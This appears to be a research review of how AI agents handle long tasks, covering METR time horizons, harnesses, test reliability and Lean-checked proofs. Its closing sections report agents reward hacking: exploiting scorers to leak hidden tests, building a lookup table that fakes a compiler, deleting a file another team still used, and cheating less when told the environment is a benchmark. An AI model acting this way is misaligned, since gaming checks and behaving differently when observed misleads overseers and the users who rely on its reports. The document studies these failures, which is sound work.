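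Much of this evidence would have to come from the companies. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam calls this irresponsible and wants Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's. Publication would let outsiders check METR's reasoning but might not settle the dispute, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

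## How long a task agents can finish, and how often

Most of the evidence that agents can finish long tasks with a fixed test comes from METR's time horizons. Critics such as Witkin and Naam object that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, but even readers who accept the tasks can easily misread the results. In February 2026, METR measured a 50% time horizon of about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, meaning that its estimated success rate was 50% on tasks that take a person that long. By the same measurements, it failed about one time in five on tasks that take a person seventy minutes.

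### From timed people to a curve

To measure how long tasks take people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them the same instructions as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people typically attempt each task (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needed one hour and another needed four, the result is two hours. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, for instance because too few people succeeded, it uses an expert's estimate.

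METR then gives the same tasks to the agents. It chooses a harness that suits the model, fixes spurious failures on a small practice set, and starts six independent runs of each task in the main set. A program marks each run as a pass or a failure. Software and human reviewers also look for runs that passed the test without doing the work, and METR rescores them where necessary.

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the chance of success *p* on a task that takes a person time *t*:

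*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope, *β*, determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success (the chance of success over the chance of failure) by 2^*β*. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that best fit the observed passes and failures, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. It can then calculate the horizon for any success rate *p*:

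horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

For 80%, the term in the first bracket is 1/4. The same curve therefore gives both horizons that METR publishes, without a separate test for the 80% figure.

### What the hours mean

The hours in a twelve-hour horizon measure how long the task would take a person, not how long an agent can work unattended. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

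A long run also doesn't show that an agent did something difficult. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the number an agent takes, since an agent that fails repeatedly can take eighty steps on a task that requires twenty. In one of its examples, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two changed anything outside its own workspace. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

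Many short tasks don't add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task, by METR's definition, is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

The people timed on the tasks are new to the project, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

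### The trend since 2025

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the measure in March 2025. It found that the time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. Agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but to struggle with stringing many steps together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 56 minutes (confidence interval 28 to 94), meaning it was expected to succeed half the time on tasks that took experts that long. The longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

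In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 hardly changed, but METR had not rerun its oldest models on the new tasks. For more recent periods, the estimated growth became faster:

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
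|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days, with old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new suite raised the estimated horizon of GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although the models were the same. METR attributes most of the difference to the new mix of tasks and to random noise, so a growth rate estimated from such data depends partly on which tasks are in the suite.

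Agents soon outgrew this suite too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as already "nearly saturated", and it had no tasks longer than thirty hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos and warned that measurements above sixteen hours were unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite includes much longer tasks and judgment tasks, and models did worse on the judgment tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

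Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year, while doubling every seven months is a little more than threefold. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between the doubling times Time Horizon 1.1 gave for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. The new figure is therefore good evidence that rapid exponential growth has continued onto longer tasks, but not that it has sped up again.

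### From 50% to 99%

An agent's time horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes (719 minutes) and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. By METR's formula, 70/719 = (1/4)^(1/*β*), so *β* = ln 4 / ln(719/70) ≈ 0.6. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third.

These two numbers determine the rest of the curve. It gives Opus 4.6 a 40% chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person twenty-four hours. The agent would reach a 90% success rate on tasks that take a person about eighteen minutes, and 99% on tasks that take about twenty seconds.

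The twenty-second figure for Opus 4.6 comes from extending a curve far beyond what the data can support, so it doesn't show that the model was unreliable at anything longer than looking up a fact. METR found that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and that a few such failures flatten the whole curve. METR then refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than fifteen minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, even though the change only added successes. Extending the refitted curve to 99% gives about four minutes instead of twenty seconds.

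Faulty tasks make the problem worse. In a suite of 228 tasks, two or three with broken tests would give a perfect agent a 1% failure rate. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that the result would be much more sensitive to broken tasks. It also cites research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts.

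The 80% horizon rests on more data than the 50% horizon and deserves more attention. METR finds that the two have grown at similar rates. If the gap between them for Opus 4.6 is typical and horizons double every 3.6 months, agents reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length about a year after they reach 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of forty hours and the same ratio between the two horizons as Opus 4.6 would have an 80% horizon of just under four hours.

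A gentle slope also means that a small gain in success rate can double the 50% horizon. With a slope of 0.6, an agent whose success rate on twelve-hour tasks rose from 50% to 60% would double its 50% horizon to twenty-four hours. With a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 52% would be enough. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of AI on tasks from across the labour market, makes this point about doubling times in general and favours measuring progress by the change in success rates. A gain of ten percentage points on day-long tasks is still substantial, but "twice as capable" would be a poor description of it.

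This sensitivity also affects direct comparisons of agents with people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which it is more reliable than the people METR timed. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months on METR's 50% trend over the same period. The comparison with people is reasonable, since they also fail long tasks. But the horizon is where the model's and people's reliability curves cross, and because both slope gently, a slight shift in either can move it a long way.

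### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

There is a simple explanation of why agents do worse on longer tasks. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of human work. Success then behaves like radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent's risk of failure is constant throughout a task, and this model fitted METR's original data well, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026). Under the model, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 that would be nearly four hours, but METR's fitted curve gives 70 minutes. GPT-5 also falls short of the prediction. METR originally measured its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but the measured figure was 25 minutes (quoted in *tdko's Shortform*,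 tdo, 2025).

The model is still useful for showing how a small improvement in reliability can greatly lengthen the horizon. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) considers a task of *n* independent steps, each with a small chance *ε* of failure. The number of steps an agent can complete at a fixed success rate is roughly proportional to 1/*ε*. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.5%, for example, doubles the number of steps the agent has an even chance of completing, from 69 to 138. Exponential growth in horizons could therefore come from error rates that keep falling by the same proportion.

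The measured curves are flatter than they would be if the risk of failure were constant, so Ord and others later concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. An agent that got through the first hour would then be less likely to fail in the next, which would be encouraging for very long projects. But Zhao proves that METR's curves cannot establish that the risk declines.

But tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. Suppose half of them have a half-life of one hour and the other half a hundred hours. The average success rate is 75% on one-hour tasks, 47% on ten-hour tasks and 44% on twenty-hour tasks. The risk of failure seems to drop sharply after the first few hours because the agent has already failed at almost all the hard tasks by then, but the risk within each task never changes. Zhao shows that any logistic horizon curve with a slope of 1 or less, which includes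 the one for Opus 4.6, could arise from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant risk.

Repeated runs can help show whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, an agent should succeed at two one-hour runs as often as it succeeds at one two-hour run. Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data and found no clear sign that the risk falls for any model. For the five strongest models in the original suite, the results suggested that it rises. In Time Horizon 1.1, nine of the ten strongest models showed the same pattern in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed on people. The test also depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. Even if the rise is real, it could mean either that mistakes compound within a task or that longer tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest.

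### Luck or inability

An agent can fail tasks at its 50% horizon by chance or because it can't do them, and METR found both kinds of failure in GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between ninety minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run passed or every run failed. That figure would have been about 60% if METR's curve captured everything that matters about a task and the rest were luck.

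This makes agents more consistent than you would expect from a 50% success rate, but it also limits how much retrying helps. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. Because it can't complete a third of the tasks, retries and a perfect verifier would raise its success rate to only about two-thirds. To do better, it would need a different approach, a better harness or a stronger model.

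The same pattern means that requiring several successes in a row shortens the horizon less than one might expect. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's finding that requiring four successes out of four shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and luck decided each run, a typical slope of 1 would imply a factor of about five.

Variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length also affects the 80% horizon. METR's figure describes a task drawn at random from those of a given length, including the unusually hard ones. For tasks of typical difficulty, success falls more steeply with length around the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is closer to the 50% one. Jonas Moss, whose work Zhao also summarises, allowed for this variation and found that it made 80% horizons about ten times longer. METR's figure is the better guide for someone who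 hands tasks over without looking at them. Staff who have learned which tasks an agent can do could give it much longer ones and still expect it to succeed 80% of the time.

### How much the numbers could move

In March 2026, METR examined how much its results depended on its own statistical choices. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive model because it was closest to the limit of the suite. These are some of the estimates for it, rounded where they follow from percentages:

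| Treatment of the data | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The choice of curve matters because there are few very long tasks to constrain it. A method that gave every model the same slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's standard method, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in slope between models is noise. Even so, most reasonable alternatives gave estimates within METR's published intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

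A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR used the private tasks alone, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, while those of most other models changed little. Almost all of the drop came from excluding four tasks about optimising machine-learning code. Opus 4.6 solved each of them in at least 86% of its attempts, while its predecessor solved none of them in more than half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and Opus 4.6 was strong at optimisation in general. METR suspects that the effect is large mostly by chance, because the suite has few tasks.

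METR is least sure about its figures for how long tasks take people. It estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are the most likely to be exaggerated, which pushes up the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR's correction for this is very uncertain, and it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1.

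Nguyen and Fithian question whether longer tasks are always harder for agents. METR's standard curve assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data, and got better predictions on tasks not used in the fit. The spline is nearly flat between two and thirty minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

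That finding mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models the old and new curves are nearly the same, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's general ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, those estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore rank and space the models well even where its minutes are misleading. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line on tasks longer than those they studied. Difficulty could level off again somewhere between day-long and week-long tasks, and agents would then progress through that range with little real improvement.

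The growth is much harder to dispute. The 50% horizon rose about two-hundredfold, from about three and a half minutes for the first version of GPT-4 to twelve hours for Opus 4.6. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 5 hours 20 minutes, the rise would be about ninetyfold.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carries the uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

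An error that grew with task length could still distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people on harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data needed to do so. If METR had, long tasks would look shorter than they are and growth would look slower. The uneven effect of expertise that Witkin suspects would instead make growth look faster. Testing for that would require timing people who already know the projects.

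## How a harness and a test make long tasks succeed

METR's horizons are based on how often a single run succeeds. People who need an agent to finish a long task usually set up its harness so that a failure loses little work. The agent tests as it goes, keeps what passes and tries the rest again.

Most such harnesses run some version of a loop in which the agent proposes a change, runs it and checks the result. The harness keeps the change if it passes, discards it if it fails, records what happened and starts another round. One example is *unsorry*, a project in which many agents prove mathematical statements in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. An agent claims an unproved statement to work on, attempts a proof and checks it with Lean. If the proof passes, the agent merges it into a shared library, where other agents can use the result in their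 own proofs.

When the test gives a score, as in Anthropic's speed task, the harness keeps a change only if the new version scores higher than the best one so far. The saved version therefore never gets worse, as long as the score is accurate.

### Records and parallel agents

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a task that lasts days produces far more. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares three harnesses that deal with this differently. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line, and an attempt ends when the conversation outgrows the window. Claude Code and OpenCode condense the conversation automatically. Condensing loses detail, so on long tasks agents also need files and logs they can reread to see what they have finished and which approaches have failed.

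In one of the longest agent projects so far, Anthropic's agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in 1995. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded using the platform described in *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which was designed to let agents build on one another's results. The platform kept a graph of the theorem statements, which agents used to decide what to prove next, and a plain-language description of each statement, which helped them find and reuse results.

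Dozens of agents then finished the work in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and produced about six billion tokens (word fragments) of output. A researcher gave only occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon. About 7% of the substantive lines came from the failed attempts, since Lean can verify a theorem even if the project it was written for fails.

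Lean also makes it unusually easy to divide the work, because an agent can rely on another agent's theorem without rereading the proof. Pieces of ordinary software, by contrast, may each pass their own tests and still fail when combined.

A harness may also have to stop an agent from giving up. *AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark of long optimisation tasks, had to add instructions telling models to persist, because those running in mini-SWE-agent tended to submit their work too early.

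### Catching mistakes early

Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single bad step ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

If a check after each step catches nine in ten failures, and the agent retries once when the check catches one, a step can still fail in two ways. The check may miss the mistake (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001), or it may catch the mistake and the retry may fail too (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.00009). The failure rate per step drops from 1% to about 0.11%, and the chance of finishing all 100 steps rises to about 90%. To do as well without checks, the agent would need a model that makes about one-ninth as many mistakes.

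Nearly all the remaining failures are mistakes that the check missed, so a better check would help more than extra retries. If the check caught only half of the failures, the chance of success would be about 60%.

The timing of the checks also matters. With a perfect test only at the end, the agent would need 2.7 complete attempts on average, or about 270 steps. With a perfect check after every step, it would need about 101 steps. A 1,000-step task would take 23,000 complete attempts with only the final test, but about 1,010 steps with a check after each one.

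Like the earlier formulas for retrying, these calculations assume that failures happen by chance. They also assume that the agent can undo its mistakes, but a harness cannot reverse some actions, such as sending an email.

### When the test is wrong

Suppose an attempt is right with probability *p*, and the test accepts every right answer but also a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right with probability

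*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The same flaw in the test does far more damage when the task is hard:

| Chance that an attempt is right | *f* = 0 | *f* = 0.001 | *f* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 99.8% | 90% |
| 1% | 100% | 91% | 17% |

A hundred attempts at the harder task produce about one right answer and ninety-nine wrong ones. If the test accepts 5% of wrong answers, about five of those pass, so roughly five in six accepted answers are wrong. More attempts make it likelier that the test accepts something, with a chance of over 97% after sixty, but the first accepted answer is still wrong five times in six. Adding a second test with the same error rate would raise the chance that an accepted answer is right from 17% to 80%, but only if the two tests' errors were independent.

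Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats wrong answers as if they passed by accident. An agent that works against the same test for days may find and exploit the test's flaws (reward hacking).

Software tests are often worse than their users assume. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) audited a widely used set of 731 programming tasks and repaired or discarded 480 of them. About 400 had the kinds of faults that make correct solutions fail, such as a test for a detail missing from the instructions. Another 34 had inadequate tests. In one, the tests covered only how a new cache handled errors, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed. Rejecting correct solutions mostly wastes attempts, but inadequate tests are more dangerous in a long task because the agent then builds on incorrect work.

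### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal mathematics comes closest to having a test that never accepts a wrong answer (*f* = 0), which makes it practical to use an agent that usually fails. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers that solved 372 major open problems. According to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026), these were under 10% of the problems OpenAI had given its AI. If one in ten attempted proofs is right, a test that accepts 5% of wrong proofs would leave nearly a third of the accepted ones wrong. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which included Lean code.

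In November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. Quantum computers can solve some problems with exponentially fewer looks at the input than ordinary computers need, usually because the input has a hidden pattern. The theorem rules out such an advantage for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs (PSI, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, 2026).

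The theorem is about polynomials. If a quantum computer queries its input *T* times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2*T*. The conjecture was that whenever such a polynomial varies appreciably, some single bit has a substantial influence on it. An ordinary computer can therefore read that bit and repeat this with the remaining bits until the probability hardly varies. The number of bits it has to read grows only as a fixed power of *T*.

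PSI ran a non-public Anthropic model in its own harness. On the third day, the system had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, and Lean accepted it. PSI then set the system to work on related problems, and in doing so it improved the result twice. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson, who co-posed the conjecture, gives two reasons for believing the proof: Lean certified it, and human experts have gone through it and understood it.

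On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture. The theorem compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. To find the determinant, you take every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiply the chosen entries, give half of the products a minus sign, and add them all up. The permanent is the same sum without the minus signs. A computer can find the determinant of an *n* × *n* grid with a number of additions and multiplications that grows as a fixed power of *n*. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant *c*. This eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*, because *n*^*k* equals 2^(*k* log *n*).

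*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. Both companies' proofs came with Lean code. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) considers this a much stronger check than a journal would normally require.

Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement someone has written in it, though, and that statement can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, but if a mistake made a theorem too easy, Lean would accept a proof of the easier statement. For about 38 of 290 OpenAI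 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did.

Two smaller problems are that Lean itself has had a bug that undermined its guarantee, and that checking a very long proof takes a powerful computer. The Fermat proof needed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Still, people can deal with all of these problems by reading the statement, fixing the bug or renting a bigger computer, without having to read 13 million lines of proof.

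### Why a training experiment is a weaker test

AI research seldom has a verifier this good, because testing a new training method usually requires a training run. The cost and the wait both limit how often the agent can revise its work and test it again. An agent can do 1,440 one-minute checks in a day, but only 52 week-long checks in a year. Running experiments in parallel shortens the wait but requires more chips.

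The results are also noisy. Checking the same proof in Lean gives the same result every time, but Liu and Han report that when Bjarnason and colleagues ran one unchanged coding agent ten times, its scores varied by 2.2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the setup. With this much noise, an agent that keeps whichever change scores best may keep one that does nothing. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, slightly less than in that study, and an agent tries 20 changes that have no effect. On average, the best of them will appear to raise the score by about 2.8 points. The agent can rerun promising changes to check whether the gains are real, but each rerun adds to the cost.

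The score may also not measure the right thing. If Lean accepts a proof of the correct statement, the theorem is proved, which is all the user wanted. But a laboratory that sees a small model improve still doesn't know whether the method will work on a large one, or whether the large model will be better at research.

Experiments do have one advantage over Lean proofs, because their scores can show partial progress. Lean gives no partial score for an unfinished proof, although it can certify intermediate results. Anthropic says Claude seems to use such partial proofs to check its ideas while looking for new results.

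### How much the harness contributes

After PSI's proof, Aaronson did not know how much the harness had contributed compared with the model. The same question arises for most agent results, and published answers differ widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark on which GPT-5 scored 46% in one harness and 12% in another. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports coding scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranging from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. But it also reports that the newer Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a harness of about 100 lines and 77.6% in a much more elaborate one.

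Some of the large gaps may depend more on how well researchers connected the harness to the benchmark than on the quality of the harness. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. Most earlier comparisons also ran each combination of model and harness only once, so they could not separate the effect of the harness from luck.

Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in the three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. No harness was consistently best. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, as did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were within five points. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% of tasks in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent, which has a single tool.

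A few combinations of harness and model did differ. OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model because it did not continue responses that hit a length limit, but it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with another. A harness can therefore lower a particular model's score, but its results with one model don't reliably predict its results with another.

The harness often has a larger effect on cost than on the success rate. Liu and Han found that with some models the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but with another it cost three to four times as much. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task. On the same tasks, changing the harness moved the success rate by 0 to 8 points and upgrading the model moved it by 4 to 10, but 50 tasks are too few to tell which change has the larger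 effect.

Weaker models seem to gain more from a good harness. *HarnessX* (2026), a system that rewrites harnesses over many rounds, raised scores by 14.5 points on average. On one benchmark, the small model Qwen3.5-9B gained 44 points, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which ran ten models in seven harnesses, gives mixed evidence. On one measure of success, stronger models' scores varied much less between harnesses (a correlation of −0.73), but the share of tasks with full marks showed almost no such pattern.

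These studies compare one working harness with another, so they do not show how a model would do without tools or tests. Their tasks are also fairly short. Only three of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks would take a person more than four hours. A harness may matter much more over several days, when agents have to keep track of work that no longer fits in the context window. The Fermat project suggests this, but it was not a controlled experiment.

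## When the test is passed but the work is not done

A harness that keeps any work that passes its tests also keeps work that only looks finished, and on long tasks this happens fairly often. METR found that agents had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks of more than eight hours (*Progress Report*, 2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* traces this finding to METR's May 2026 Frontier Risk Report.

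The true share could be higher, because cheating is hard to find. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), reviewers inspected suspiciously high scores by hand on some tasks and used another model to flag runs on others. Both methods raised many false alarms. When the reviewers then read every run in three groups of tasks, they found far more attempts to cheat, many of which had failed. METR rescores runs when it finds cheating, so it is mainly undetected cheating that inflates its time horizons.

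The time horizon measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how cheating was counted. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. According to Metavert, the 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. Excluding the runs probably overstates the model's ability, because an agent has most reason to cheat on tasks it can't do honestly. Counting them all as failures may understate it, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. The Decoder reports that METR does not think the model is far ahead of its rivals, so the 270-hour figure probably reflects cheating more than skill.

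### Attacks on the scorer

Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating targeted the scoring. On one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Benchmark designers often leave such openings. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight recurring flaws from a study of past incidents and turns them into a checklist. It also introduces BenchJack, a system that uses coding agents to search a benchmark for ways to cheat.

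The newest models differ widely in how often they take such shortcuts. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tested models in 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

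A low cheating rate in a test may not carry over to real work, though. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task built to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice began the prompt by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement made almost no difference to Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice spent a couple of days on a single environment and calls the result very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a safety benchmark could make a model look more honest than it is.

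### Programs that fit only the visible tests

An agent can also get full marks for unfinished work without tampering with the scorer. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser (1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system core (110,000 lines). The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. A second, hidden set tests the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test combines all three in one query.

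The hidden tests require nothing that the specification doesn't, and the reference program passes both sets. A program that does what the specification asks should therefore have a gap of zero, where

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Agents almost always got close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some short tasks also had large gaps. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one.

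The most blatant case involved a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up the answers in that table, scoring 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The harness selected the table version because its visible score was higher.

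Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote parts that worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count both kinds of failure as reward hacking, which seems a little broad, since an agent that can't combine the parts will do worse on the hidden tests without exploiting anything. Both are equally misleading to someone who sees only the visible score.

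### Changes that maintainers would reject

Tests also leave out things people care about. METR (2026) checked this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes written by agents, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

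Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The agents' overall success rates were 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores.

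Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but others only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Poor style makes the code harder to build on, but it isn't a false success in the same sense.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, which improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems. The study is therefore better evidence of how well passing tests indicate finished work than of what agents can do now.

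### Cheating that spreads between agents

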